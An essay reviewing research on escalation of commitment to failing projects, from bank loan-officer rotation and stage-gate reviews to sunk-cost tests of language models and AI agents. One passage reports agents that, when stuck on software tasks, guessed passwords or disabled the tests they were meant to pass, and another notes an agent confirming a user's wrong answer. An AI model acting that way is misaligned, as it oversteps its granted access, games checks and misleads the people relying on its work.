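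Other research casts doubt on how common the problem is. *The prevalence of the disposition effect in mutual funds' trades* found that American share funds, on average, sell at a loss more readily than at a gain. A substantial minority do the opposite, but this had no observable effect on their performance. An and Argyle (2020), in *Overselling winners and losers*, found that fund managers tend to sell both their biggest winners and their biggest losers. The selling pushes prices down, and returns are higher afterwards. A successor who sells an inherited loser may therefore do so just before its price recovers. A fund whose managers already sell losers quickly could do worse under someone who sells them faster.

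### A trigger that loan officers could avoid

Banks can replace a loan's evaluator without waiting for a manager to leave. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on commitment*, studied commercial lending in which worsening loans were monitored more closely or assigned to a new officer. Both measures reduced escalation. But they began only when an officer classified the borrower as a greater risk, and some officers resisted doing so.

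An officer may deliberately avoid the intervention because she doesn't want someone checking her work or taking her client. Or she may resist it because she sincerely believes the borrower will recover, as the participants who were most enthusiastic about the valve believed it would when its sales disappointed. In either case, the loans that most need a new evaluator may never reach one.

This also makes the procedure hard to assess. In a hypothetical example, a bank has 100 worsening loans that it should stop funding, and it keeps funding any loan its officers don't downgrade.

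| | Original officer always decides | New officer takes over after a downgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Loans that officers downgrade | 80 | 50 |
| Share of downgraded loans the bank stops funding | 50% | 70% |
| Loans the bank stops funding | 40 | 35 |
| Loans the bank continues to fund | 60 | 65 |

New officers stop funding a much larger share of the loans they see, but the bank still funds five more bad loans than before. The procedure would leave that number unchanged only if the original officers still downgraded about 57 of the 100. A comparison limited to downgraded loans would not show this increase. It could also make the new officers look more effective than they are, because the original officers would probably keep the borderline loans and hand over the hopeless ones.

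The same temptation exists in US weapons programmes close to a legal cost threshold. A bank could reduce the temptation by using a trigger that the officer doesn't control, such as missed payments, but that usually means acting later. An officer can also postpone missed payments by lending the borrower more money.

### Rotation on a fixed schedule

A loan officer has a reason to stay silent if doing so can keep a successor away, but that incentive changes when the successor is coming anyway. In *Information and incentives inside the firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) studied a multinational bank in Argentina with a policy recommending that no loan officer keep the same business client for more than three years.

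The figures below come from the 2008 working paper. The data cover 1,248 firms and 100 loan officers from 1997 to 2004, though most of the analysis stops in 2001. Officers recommended how much to lend to each firm and also rated its risk every month, so they were reporting on their own work. They could choose a rating of 1 (safest), 2 or 3, but had to give firms in default a 4 or 5.

The bank did not apply its rule every time. For most of the first two and a half years, an officer had less than a 5% chance of losing a given client in any month. If she still had the client after 34 months, she had a 58% chance of losing it within the next three months. The timing depended only on when she had taken over the client, not on how the client was doing, so she could anticipate it.

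Hertzberg and colleagues tested whether the ratings predicted which firms would default within a year. They controlled for other banks' ratings of the same firms at the same time, so that they wouldn't mistake a change in a firm's fortunes for a change in the officer's honesty.

| Time with the same officer | Extra chance of default for a firm rated 2 rather than 1, in percentage points |
|---|---|
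| End of first year | 20 |
| End of second year | 0 |
| End of third year, with rotation imminent | 28 |

By the end of the second year, a firm rated 2 was no more likely to default than one rated 1. Officers had been giving risky firms good ratings. During the third year they downgraded these firms, and the average rating worsened by 12% of a standard deviation.

Getting to know clients better would have improved the officers' ratings steadily, so it doesn't explain this pattern. The bank also had a computer-generated rating, based on accounts, collateral and repayment history, that officers could not adjust. It showed no similar pattern, which suggests that officers were collecting information as usual but leaving some of it out of their own ratings.

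The best evidence for the effect of expecting a check comes from officers who kept their clients after the third year. Their ratings had improved before the end of that year as much as those of officers who were replaced. No successor had looked at these loans, so a fresh view can't explain the improvement.

### Why an officer would confess

Officers had good reason to hide bad news. Downgrading a firm in the third year of a relationship reduced the number of firms an officer later managed by 15%, or one or two clients for an officer with the typical ten. But the penalty was larger if the officer said nothing and her successor downgraded the firm. The working paper reports that it was two to four times as large in its introduction, and four to five times in its results. A new officer who downgraded a client soon after taking over suffered no penalty.

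The researchers explain this with a model in which a loan reveals both whether an officer lends well and whether she notices trouble. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the prospect of a successor can change her decision. Suppose the bank thinks an officer is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. Skilled officers make good loans 80% of the time and unskilled ones 20%. When a loan is bad, skilled officers notice 75% of the time and unskilled ones 25%. An officer has noticed that one of her loans is bad, and if she says nothing, the bank will assume she has noticed nothing.

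| What happens next | Chance, in the bank's view, that she is skilled |
|---|---|
| She reports the problem | 43% |
| She stays silent and has no successor | 52% |
| She stays silent and her successor reports it | 8% |
| She stays silent and her successor misses it | 62% |

Without a successor, the officer who made the loan does better by staying silent about the problem. A successor who is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled has an even chance of noticing it. Silence then leaves the officer with an average of 35%, so she does better by reporting the problem. The successor has no reason to hide anything, because someone else made the loan.

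The threat does not work on everyone. If skilled officers noticed only 60% of bad loans and unskilled ones 40%, reporting the problem would leave her with 27%, while staying silent would leave her with 40% on average, so she would still hide it. At the Argentine bank, the oldest quarter of officers, those over 38, did not change their ratings as rotation approached, and neither kind of downgrade significantly affected their careers. The pattern was stronger where officers had lent a firm more money, which fits the idea that they were protecting their own record.

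New officers rarely downgraded the firms they inherited. Downgrades were about ten times as common in the six months before the expected rotation as in the six months after it. Around a rotation, the outgoing and incoming officers' ratings predicted default equally well. So the new officers don't appear to have exaggerated bad news at their predecessors' expense, as new chief executives might. They seem to have added little to what the outgoing officers had already admitted, although the outgoing officers may have admitted it because they expected a successor.

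### Whether sound borrowers lost their loans

More honest ratings did not simply lead to less lending. A firm whose rating worsened by the average amount before rotation could expect to lose between 5.2% and 8.5% of its loans from the bank. But total lending to the firms in the study rose. Between five and two quarters before the expected rotation, the bank's lending increased by 41% relative to other banks' lending to the same firms. (That figure treats a change in logarithms as a percentage, and an exact conversion gives about 51%.)

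Hertzberg and colleagues argue that the bank lent more because it could now tell good borrowers from bad ones. If they are right, the prospect of a check reduced both late stops and false stops. But officers' bonuses rose with the revenue from their clients, so some may have pushed through a last loan before handing a client over. The bank's lending followed the ratings significantly only in the year before rotation, which counts against this explanation.

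A bank should also be careful about acting on a downgrade alone, because only 37% of firms rated 2 and 49% of those rated 3 defaulted within a year. A bank that cut off every firm rated 2 would abandon many that would otherwise have survived, and might push some of them into default.

### What rotation can cost

A loan officer who leaves a client takes some knowledge with her. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, describe a second problem, which arises when the important information is soft, meaning that nobody else can verify it. Suppose an officer lends to a shopkeeper because he seems honest, and the loan goes bad soon after a colleague takes over. The bank can't tell whether the first officer misjudged the shopkeeper or the second neglected him. If neither officer expects to be blamed, both may put in less effort. *Costs of Job Rotation* uses data on individual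 loans to show that compulsory rotation can make results worse under these conditions.

That helps explain why rotation worked in Argentina. Officers there had to collect verifiable figures every month for the computer rating, which limited how far they could neglect a client. Outsiders could also see whether a firm had defaulted.

Rotation may be hardest to use where escalation is worst. *Relationship banking and escalating commitments to bad loans* compared small Texas banks between 1994 and 2002 and found that those in smaller counties escalated more on bad loans than those in larger ones. Lenders in a small county probably know their borrowers well, which makes it harder to cut them off. Replacing a lender would therefore lose much of what the bank knows about its borrowers, and a bank with two loan officers has few replacements to choose from.

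Since officers responded to the threat of rotation even when they kept their clients, Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could rotate officers at random and replace fewer of them. Random timing would also remove the low-threat second year, in which ratings became useless. But it would make the threat weaker when the three-year rule would have applied. The average relationship at the Argentine bank lasted 22 months. A constant monthly chance of rotation that produced the same average would give an officer a 13% chance of losing a client in any quarter, compared with 58% in the quarter when the three-year rule took effect. We can't tell from the Argentine data whether a 13% chance would be enough to make an officer report a bad loan.

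## Handing the decision to software

Software has no career to protect, so it might seem a better judge of a failing project than either the manager who started it or her successor. An organization could let software decide whether to continue, or let it make the earlier investments in the hope that a manager will find it easier to write off money she didn't spend herself. Most of the evidence from decisions with real money concerns the second approach, in which software invests first and a person then decides whether to continue.

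### Auction bids placed by software

Herrmann, Kundisch and Rahman (2012), in *Beating Irrationality*, studied a German website that ran 6,995 pay-per-bid auctions between August 2009 and May 2010. Each bid cost 50 cents, usually raised the price by one cent, and extended the countdown by 10 to 20 seconds. The last bidder won. The site didn't refund bidding fees, but in most auctions it let losers buy the product at a posted price minus the fees they had paid. People could bid by hand or have software bid for them.

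The website ordered these products from other online retailers, so its records showed what a customer could have paid elsewhere. Herrmann and colleagues called a purchase irrational if the loser's price was higher than that even after her fees were deducted. Their main analysis covers 230 people who had bought this way at least once and declined at least once. These people faced 3,153 decisions in which buying would have been irrational, and they bought in 240 of them.

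Each bid placed by hand raised the odds of an irrational purchase by about 10%, compared with 5% for each bid placed by software. Software users started with higher odds, so it took about 21 bids before they were less likely than manual bidders to make such a purchase. Buyers placed 67 bids on average. After that many bids, the odds were 533 times as high for manual bidders, and 62 times as high for software users, as for a manual bidder who had placed no bids.

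These figures probably overstate the sunk cost effect, because the fees also bought a discount. Suppose a phone has a posted price of €400 and costs €340 elsewhere. A loser who placed 20 bids can buy it for €390, which is €50 more than elsewhere. A loser who placed 100 bids pays €350, only €10 more, and may not bother to look for a cheaper shop. But bidders got the same discount whether or not they used software, so it doesn't explain why the odds rose half as fast for those who did.

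Bidders chose when to use the software, and that choice might explain the result. Herrmann and colleagues compared the same people across auctions, which rules out lasting differences such as a taste for risk. But someone might use the software for a product she only half wants and bid manually for one she is determined to own. The researchers also matched software users with manual bidders of similar age, experience and recent bidding, and found much the same result, but none of those characteristics shows how much a person wanted a particular product.

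The software also required users to set in advance how many bids it could place and within what price range. Having already decided how much to risk may have made it easier for them to walk away. The researchers credit software users' lower effort and emotional attachment, but they measured neither directly. They suggest experiments that randomly assign people to use the software.

### First choices made by an algorithm

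The poker experiments in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* come closer to that, because the researchers controlled who made the first bet. Besides the 49-player experiment described earlier, they ran one with 51 players and a preregistered one with 80 people online. In both, people again backed their own first bets more often than a computer's. They backed the computer's bets more often when it followed the odds than when it bet at random.

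Letting the algorithm bet first therefore made players more likely to fold bad hands, but also good ones. Folding kept 100 points. With a 90% chance of losing, a second bet returned 30 points on average, so betting left a player 70 points worse off than folding. With a 40% chance of losing, the bet returned 180 points on average, so folding left her 80 points worse off than betting.

Players' decisions had a higher expected score after the algorithm's bets than after players' own bets. But the algorithm bet only on hands with a better than even chance of not losing, so players in those rounds had better cards, and the higher score doesn't show that they played them better.

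If software had also made the second decision, it would have avoided both errors by following a single rule of betting whenever the chance of losing was below two thirds. The odds are rarely known in real projects, so the software would have to weigh uncertain evidence. Researchers have begun to test whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, can do this without escalating.

### A language model in Staw's task

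In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The table compares its decisions over 2,000 runs with those of the people in the replication by Dhanda and colleagues. Each figure is the average amount, out of $20 million, given to the division that had received the first investment.

| | o4-mini | People |
|---|---|---|
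| Bad results, made the first choice | $4.65 million | $8.41 million |
| Bad results, inherited it | $5.18 million | $6.99 million |
| Good results, made the first choice | $14.41 million | $11.49 million |
| Good results, inherited it | $14.19 million | $9.02 million |

The model responded much more strongly to results than people did. After bad results, it gave less to a division it had chosen itself, the reverse of the responsibility effect. But responsibility may not explain this difference, because only the runs in which the model made the first choice included a warning that its job depended on sound judgement. The task also does not show whether giving $4.65 million was a better decision than giving $8.41 million.

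In another 2,000 runs, o4-mini advised an executive who had made the first investment alone and now proposed what to do next. The table shows how often it endorsed the proposal.

| | Proposal to reinvest | Proposal to switch divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad results | 0% | 12.6% |
| Good results | 5.6% | 85.8% |

The model endorsed none of the 500 proposals to reinvest after failure, but this is less impressive because it also rejected most proposals to switch. After good results, it nearly always opposed putting more money into the recovering division and usually favoured moving the money away. A company that followed this advice would have avoided funding failing divisions for too long, but it would also have wrongly stopped funding many successful ones. When the same model decided alone, it gave successful divisions over $14 million, and this inconsistency suggests a problem with the prompts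 or the scoring.

Barkett and colleagues then had two copies of o4-mini exchange three rounds of messages after bad results. The copies escalated in 249 of 251 runs (99.2%) when they were equals, and in 115 of 249 (46.2%) when one made the decision and the other only advised. o4-mini had never given the failing division more than $8 million when it decided alone after its own choice had failed, so adding a second copy did not protect against escalation here.

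The size of these investments is unclear. The paper gives the average share for the consumer division as 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, which cannot produce its overall average of 0.487. Those two figures are identical to the escalation rates, so they are probably a mistake. The counts fit the reported significance test.

### Whether the prompts invited the answer

In the last study, o4-mini played a vice-president who had championed a failing division for over 20 years. His stock options depended on it, his job was insecure, and he was going through a divorce while paying for a child's college tuition. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

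With this prompt, Barkett and colleagues came close to asking the model to escalate. They told it to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs, reputation and professional identity, and the stock options gave the character a selfish reason to invest. They compared the result with an even split rather than with the model's choice when given the same figures and no character to play, so they can't say how much the character contributed to the result.

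The 2,000 runs also contain less information than responses from 2,000 people would. The published quartiles imply that at least half the runs produced one of just two answers, 64.61% or 83.60%. Still, the result is a useful warning that a model instructed to act as a project's champion may produce the decision a champion would make.

Models' training data may also include descriptions of these experiments. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested whether this matters by naming the experiment in some prompts. In a conformity task, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group's wrong answer when the experiment was unnamed, but did so 83.3% of the time when it was named. Yet the model showed virtually no sunk cost effect in any of 12 conditions, with or without the experiment's name. The wording of the sunk cost prompts may also have contributed to this result, because they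 said that continuing the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 older models for 30 biases, including escalation, and found each bias in at least some of them. But a 2026 study by Pagliaro, cited by Bose, found weak or negligible sunk cost effects in eight models.

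Mentioning past spending can also raise the probability a model gives to continuing, even when the model always answers no. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that a model called Jev answered versions of Arkes and Blumer's aeroplane problem 2,000 times and never chose to invest. But in the original version, mentioning past spending raised the average probability it gave to investing from 1% to between 6% and 7%. In an edited version, the probability rose from zero to just over 9%. Some increase may be reasonable in the original problem, where the nearly finished plane costs less to complete. The increase could affect a company that used the probabilities to rank its projects, but not one that used only the yes-or-no answers.

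### Agents with a history of failed work

In all these tests, the model read about an investment and answered a few questions. An AI agent is a model that takes many actions in a row to complete a task. It keeps rereading a growing record of its own work, so its situation is closer to that of a manager several years into a project.

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave agents questions about fictional people and organizations, along with a record of ten earlier search steps. Some records followed a trail that could not lead to the answer, and others of the same length covered irrelevant documents. Xiao and Yu then checked whether the agents' next searches found the productive trail.

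Eight of nine models were less likely to switch after the dead-end record than after the irrelevant one. For seven of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, and they still switched in more than 80% of runs. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87% of runs after the irrelevant record and 23.5% after the dead end. Instructing agents to continue from where they had left off may have contributed to these drops. Every dead-end trail was useless, so the test could not show whether an agent that switched more readily would also abandon good trails.

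Describing the earlier work in the prompt as the agent's own or as another assistant's made no detectable difference. For these agents, the content of the record seems to matter more than who produced it, so handing the same notes to a new agent may achieve little. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) supports this with a different test, in which failed steps left in an agent's record lowered its later success by more than the added length could explain. Starting a new agent without the record might help, but it would lose whatever the first one had learned, much as a company loses a manager's knowledge when it replaces them.

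The person asking can bias the software too. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, while Xiao and Yu detected no drop for Opus 5. A manager who asks software to check her overly optimistic forecast could therefore have it wrongly confirmed. Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading answer made several more accurate but one, MiniMax M2.5, less accurate.

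### Giving agents a way to stop

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on both failing and sound work. They gave eight AI models software repair tasks and added obstacles, such as a folder the model had no permission to change. Some obstacles needed outside help, while others went away if the model tried again, so a model could continue too long or give up too soon.

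After seven or eight steps, agents typically had enough evidence that they were stuck, but about a third of those that needed help kept going until they had used all 80. Some guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Chen and colleagues then added a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions to use it for lasting problems the agent couldn't fix. The share of runs that used all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The tool also led agents to hand over a few tasks that would have recovered.

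One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool, so the researchers added a monitor that prompted a review whenever the evidence showed the agent was stuck. With the monitor, the model succeeded 21.8% of the time once the obstacle was gone, up from 7.6%. The agent doesn't decide when a review begins, which gives the monitor an advantage over the bank procedure that loan officers could avoid by not downgrading a client.

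Training agents to persist can help or hurt, depending on the task. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that agents trained on longer examples recovered better from setbacks, but kept working on tasks they had already solved and sometimes broke them. On one task, agents trained on examples twice as long succeeded in three of eight attempts instead of five, but eight attempts are weak evidence.

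A monitor that looks for a clear obstacle would also miss many failures. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) finds that the most common mistake in failed runs is an overall strategy that cannot work. In about 43% of the failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point.

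## Review points in product development and software projects

Some projects fail so gradually that no single event prompts anyone to stop them. A company can guard against this by scheduling review points, when someone must decide afresh whether to continue. Product developers often use the stage-gate process, which Robert Cooper introduced in a 1988 article.

*Medical Devices with Embedded Sensor Systems* describes a process with six stages: finding ideas, scoping, a business plan, development, testing and launch. At each of the five gates between stages, managers known as gatekeepers decide whether to pay for the next stage. Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2017) describe the usual choice as "Go/Kill", made after checking what the project has delivered so far. They also consider less drastic options, such as a backup plan, a delay, or a waiver that lets a project through despite a gap.

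A company that uses review points never has to commit the whole budget at once. If a $10 million product looks hopeless after the first $500,000, the company can keep the other $9.5 million. But this only works if the gatekeepers recognize a hopeless product early and are willing to stop it.

### How failing products get through the gates

*Stage-Gate Escalation* (Klingebiel and Esser, 2020) examines how the phone maker Sony Ericsson divided money among its projects. In the early stages, people knew too little about a product to show that its business case was wrong. Better information came later, but by then managers were concentrating on finishing the product and were less inclined to update the business case. When somebody did revise the case downwards, the project attracted more attention, which seemed to make managers less likely to stop it. The paper reports the same three patterns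 at a second company.

The third pattern could also arise because managers revise the business case only for products they hope to rescue, and drop the others. Products with revised cases would then survive more often even if the revisions had no effect.

Continuing at a late gate is not always a mistake. If a product costs $10 million in total but will earn only $4 million once it is on sale, finishing it is still worthwhile when less than $4 million of the cost remains to be spent.

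| Gate before | Still to spend | Effect of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Development | $9.5 million | saves $5.5 million |
| Testing | $4 million | makes no difference |
| Launch | $2 million | loses $2 million |

Stopping a project saves the most money before development begins, when nobody can yet prove that the product will disappoint. By the last gate the forecast may be much more accurate, but the company should launch even though the project as a whole loses $6 million. A company with products like this would gain more from cheap early tests of its most doubtful assumptions than from stricter gatekeepers at the end.

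How gatekeepers think may also affect escalation. Eliëns and colleagues' *Rational versus intuitive gatekeeping* (2018) found that gatekeepers who thought rationally were less likely to escalate in the early stages than those who followed their intuition. This result appeared in both a correlational study and an experiment that randomly assigned experienced practitioners to think rationally or intuitively. The paper recommends training gatekeepers to think rationally and making more use of decision rules and templates. However, a later experiment with 366 respondents found that a rational style did not reduce escalation, while an intuitive style reduced it among people in a good mood.

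Review gates can also produce the escalation they are meant to prevent. Van der Pas and van der Pas note in *Escalation of commitment in NPD and cost saving IT projects* that, according to escalation theory, people who decide at two gates in a row will tend to confirm their first decision. In *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, Schmidt (1996) found that people became less committed over successive review points, but the effect of responsibility on commitment did not shrink.

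### Stopping the right projects

Gates can also end projects that should continue. *Get fat fast* raises this possibility for projects whose workload people usually underestimate at the start. Suppose a company expects to spend $4 million on a product worth $7 million. After spending $2 million, the team discovers that it needs another $4 million rather than $2 million. A committee that compares the project with its plan sees a 50% overrun and may stop it, even though the company would get a product worth $7 million for another $4 million.

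Klingebiel and Rammer (2021), in *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, found that companies that dropped products during development ran more projects, and more varied ones, than companies that didn't. They also tended to release money in steps, employ dedicated portfolio managers and reward people for abandoning projects efficiently. Having many projects probably makes stopping one easier, because the team and the money can move to another. These findings are correlational, so they do not show that a company with three projects would choose better if it hired a portfolio manager.

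Sarangee and colleagues asked 31 managers and engineers how their companies had reduced commitment to 15 products they eventually terminated. According to *De-escalation Mechanisms in High-technology Product Innovation*, the methods included internal competitions, benchmarking, thorough product testing and continual checks of the project's assumptions. Some teams dropped a feature rather than the whole product.

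Liang cites this study as finding no team that used a stopping rule to limit escalation. Fifteen projects are too few to prove that such rules are rare, since even if 18% of similar projects used one, a sample of this size would have about a 5% chance of including none. But if stopping rules work, researchers would be most likely to find them in terminated projects, so finding none is still informative.

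Goals set at the start of a project might partly serve as a stopping rule. *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment* describes research in which specific or extremely difficult goals made people less willing to continue a troubled software project. In later experiments, escalation rose with goal difficulty up to a point and then fell. A moderately ambitious target may therefore lead to more escalation than an easy or extreme one.

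### Five chances to stop

*The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* (Jackson, Howes and colleagues, 2018) tested whether repeated opportunities to reconsider are enough to make people abandon a failing project. In an extended version of Arkes and Blumer's problem, 110 American undergraduates played a vice-president developing a device to hide planes from radar. After an initial investment, they learned four times that the project was unfinished and needed more money. Each time, they could abandon it or choose how much to invest within a set range.

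Jackson and colleagues report that 68% of the students never abandoned the project. That figure comes from a statistical model rather than a count, and it may be too high. Students who stopped took no further part, so 68% could be the chance that a student who reached the last decision chose to continue. A rough calculation from the sample sizes in the paper suggests that about half the students continued to the end, which is still a large share for a project that produced only bad news.

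The students who continued became less generous. The table shows the model's estimates of what they gave.

| Decision | Amount they could give | Average given | Above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5–10 million | $6.30 million | $1.30 million |
| 2 | $3–6 million | $3.45 million | $0.45 million |
| 3 | $2–5 million | $2.24 million | $0.24 million |
| 4 | $4–7 million | $4.12 million | $0.12 million |
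| 5 | $1–4 million | $1.06 million | $0.06 million |

The amount the students added to the minimum shrank, but they did not spend less every time, because the fourth decision had a higher minimum than the third. At these averages, a student who continued to the end would have spent $10.87 million on the decisions after the first, of which $10 million was the minimum required to keep the project going.

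A real committee that doubts a project can make the same compromise by cutting the budget but letting the work go on. This wastes money if the project is failing and may underfund it if it is sound. A company could rule out the compromise by requiring gatekeepers either to fund a stage properly or to end the project.

The students also became angrier and less confident as the bad news continued. Anger did not predict their next decision. Students who were more confident after one decision were more likely to continue at the next, but this link was barely statistically significant.

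Earlier experiments with repeated decisions found different patterns. In one that Jackson and colleagues describe, people invested heavily after the first failure, cut back at the second decision and increased their investment at the third. In another, with ten decisions, they escalated at first and de-escalated afterwards. The students in the 2018 study didn't risk their own money or earn anything for choosing well, so managers might stop sooner than they did, though having reputations to defend could also make managers stop later.

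### When continuing feels like doing something

The question a review committee asks may matter as much as the number of reviews. The committee can ask whether to fund the next stage, or whether to halt a project that will otherwise continue. The first approach is a termination default, meaning that a project ends unless someone acts to continue it. It seems safer because people often leave things as they are.

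Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, found that framing a choice as action or inaction could increase escalation. Participants read about a radar project that had used half of its $10 million budget when another firm started selling a better design. In one version, they could act to authorize more money, or do nothing and let the project end. In the other, the company had already approved the whole budget, and they could act to stop the project, or do nothing and let it continue. All participants rated their willingness to continue from 0 to 100.

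| Participants | Had to act to continue | Had to act to stop | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong students | 57.2 | 39.8 | 0.62 |
| American adults online | 53.5 | 45.0 | 0.27 |
| American adults online, second experiment | 49.5 | 38.9 | 0.31 |
| Hong Kong students, second experiment, first answer | 54.0 | 46.5 | 0.27 |
| The same students after imagining how they would feel | 54.3 | 44.0 | 0.41 |

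Feldman and Wong propose that bad news makes people feel they should do something. For example, people blame a football coach whose team has just lost more for keeping the same players than for changing them. The option that looks like action then becomes more attractive, even if it means putting more money into a failing project. Participants who had to act to continue the project also expected to feel more joy if it succeeded (90.7 out of 100, compared with 80.1).

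The pooled effect was d = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53). For the last experiment, Feldman and Wong used the larger effect from the students' second answers. With the first answers, the pooled effect would be about 0.33, and two of the four experiments would not be statistically significant on their own. All four used the same story, so the result may not apply to other kinds of project.

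The last two experiments also included a version that did not say which option counted as action. Its average ratings, 41.8 and 42.4, were closer to those of people who had to act to stop. Having to act to continue therefore seems to have raised people's willingness more than having to act to stop lowered it.

This conflicts with one of the counter-game experiments, in which people became more entrapped when their payments continued automatically. This may be because players could continue without deciding anything, whereas Feldman and Wong required everyone to answer. Their experiments could not measure the main advantage of a termination default, which is that it ends projects nobody gets around to reviewing.

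To see how much that could matter, suppose a company has 100 failing projects and 100 sound ones, and its committee has time to review only 70 of each. Under either rule, the committee continues 63 of the 70 sound projects it reviews. Of the 70 failing projects it reviews, it continues 28 if it has to act to stop them and 35 if it has to act to continue them.

| | Projects continue unless stopped | Projects end unless approved |
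|---|---|---|
| Failing projects that continue without review | 30 | 0 |
| Failing projects the committee continues | 28 | 35 |
| Late stops | 58 | 35 |
| False stops | 7 | 37 |

The termination default prevents 23 late stops even though it makes the committee more lenient, but it also causes 30 false stops. People running sound projects would probably press the committee for a decision before their money ran out, which would save some of those projects, but people running failing projects might do the same.

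A company could try to keep termination as the default while also presenting it as an action. The chair could ask the committee to choose between funding the next stage and moving the team to a named project on Monday, instead of asking whether to approve the next stage. The project would still end if the committee didn't choose. Feldman and Wong advise decision-makers to separate action from inaction at key decision points, but they didn't test a question in which both options were actions.

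### What stopped troubled software projects

Software projects can be in trouble for a long time before anyone is sure of it, because unfinished code is hard to inspect. *Cutting Your Losses*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review by researchers who had examined more than 40 troubled projects over eight years, describes how some of them ended. It draws on surveys and case studies, including a 1999 exploratory study by Keil and Robey of how organizations turn such projects around. It also cites a survey in which information systems auditors said that 30% to 40% of all IT projects escalate to some degree.

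In the cases the article recounts, somebody senior eventually acted, usually after pressure from outside the project. In 1992, for example, California signed a $75.5 million contract for a child support system that it expected to take three years. By 1995 the estimated cost was $260 million. In January 1997 an independent firm concluded that the project's problems would probably never be solved, and in April a state assembly committee asked how bad a project had to get before the state considered ending it. The state's chief information officer cancelled the project in November, ten months after the firm's review, at a cost of up to $345 million.

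### Denver's baggage system

Denver began building a new airport in late 1989 and planned to open it in autumn 1993. The city originally expected each airline to provide its own baggage system, and in 1991 United Airlines hired BAE Automated Systems to build one for its concourse. The airport's managers did not decide until 1992 that they wanted a single computerized system for all 20 airlines. The system would use 3,100 automated carts to carry more than 1,000 bags a minute, at least twice as fast as a conveyor belt. In April 1992, after seeing a prototype, the city gave BAE a $175.6 million contract.

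According to Wrike, a company that sells project management software, a consultant had already told the city that the plan was too complex. BAE's schedule of about 18 months should also have caused concern, because a simpler system in Munich had taken two years to build and another six months to test around the clock.

Construction problems caused the airport to miss its October 1993 opening date, and the baggage system then delayed it further. In April 1994 the city invited reporters to watch a test with 7,000 bags. So much went wrong that BAE had to stop the test, and reporters saw clothes piled under the tracks. Mayor Wellington Webb postponed the opening indefinitely. At first he remained committed to the system and said the airport would not open until he saw it work.

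The cost of delay helped change Webb's mind. Calleam's *Denver International Airport Baggage System Case Study* puts the cost of maintaining the empty airport and paying interest on its loans at $1.1 million a day. At that rate, a little over five months of delay cost as much as the entire baggage contract. As the bill grew, Webb had to decide how to open the airport soonest rather than whether the system was worth finishing.

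The city hired an outside consultant, whose report made it respectable to go back to an ordinary manual system and let officials blame BAE for the trouble. By early August 1994, Webb had ordered a backup in which workers would move bags with propane-powered tugs and carts. Officials called it temporary, so they did not have to admit that the original decision had been a mistake.

Webb had not prepared the airlines for this, and United tried to block it. After negotiations, the city divided the contract and let United continue with BAE on a smaller, partly automated system for its own concourse, much like the one United had ordered in 1991. The other two concourses used the manual system. The airport opened in late February 1995, 16 months late and nearly $2 billion over budget.

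In *De-Escalating Information Technology Projects* (2000), Montealegre and Keil divide the retreat from a failing project into four phases: recognizing the problem, re-examining the original plan, searching for an alternative and carrying out an exit. Companies can easily overlook the search for an alternative when they design a review. A committee that can only choose between a troubled system and no system has a strong reason to continue. If Denver's airport had built the manual backup alongside the automated baggage system from the start, it might have opened on time, or at least months earlier. The backup would have looked like wasted money if the automated system had worked.

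Some people think such persistence can be rational. *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational* (Zulkey, 2023) quotes Nicholas Berente, a professor of information technology at the University of Notre Dame, as saying that the Denver project became "very politicized". An official who could lose an election may have sensible personal reasons to continue, as may a manager who would lose her colleagues' trust by stopping. Letting the official call the retreat temporary removes some of those reasons.

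### Two outside reviews of one project

The London Stock Exchange's Taurus project shows that a new decision-maker is of little use unless someone has made it part of his job to decide whether the project should continue. Taurus was supposed to replace paper in the settlement of share trades. Peter Rawlins became the exchange's chief executive in 1989, when Taurus was already under way, and later said he had doubted it from the start. Since he had not launched it and did not favour it, he might have been expected to stop it. But colleagues told him that Taurus was in good hands, and he left it alone for three years.

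In August 1991, after two delays, the exchange asked the consulting firm Coopers & Lybrand to review the project. One of the firm's partners was already overseeing Taurus full time. The firm concluded that the system was still feasible but would be ready a year later than planned, and the board approved funding until March 1993.

By mid-1992, the exchange had spent £14 million modifying a software package, a job it had expected to cost £1 million, and the work was only half done. That autumn Rawlins refused a request for 18 more Coopers consultants and hired a different firm, Andersen Consulting. Andersen's eight-page report found that the design was still incomplete and that Taurus needed another three years. Rawlins expected the board to dismiss this unless Coopers agreed, so he asked a senior Coopers partner to look again. The second Coopers report was broadly consistent with Andersen's.

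The board cancelled Taurus in March 1993, after spending more than £80 million. Financial firms had spent an estimated £400 million preparing for it. Rawlins had offered to take the blame, which he thought helped persuade the board to stop, and he resigned the same day.

Andersen's different verdict may reflect its independence, but Andersen also had more evidence, since its report followed 16 months of further trouble after the first review. We can't tell whether it would have recommended stopping in 1991. The later Coopers report suggests that even reviewers with a stake in a project may change their minds once the evidence is strong enough.

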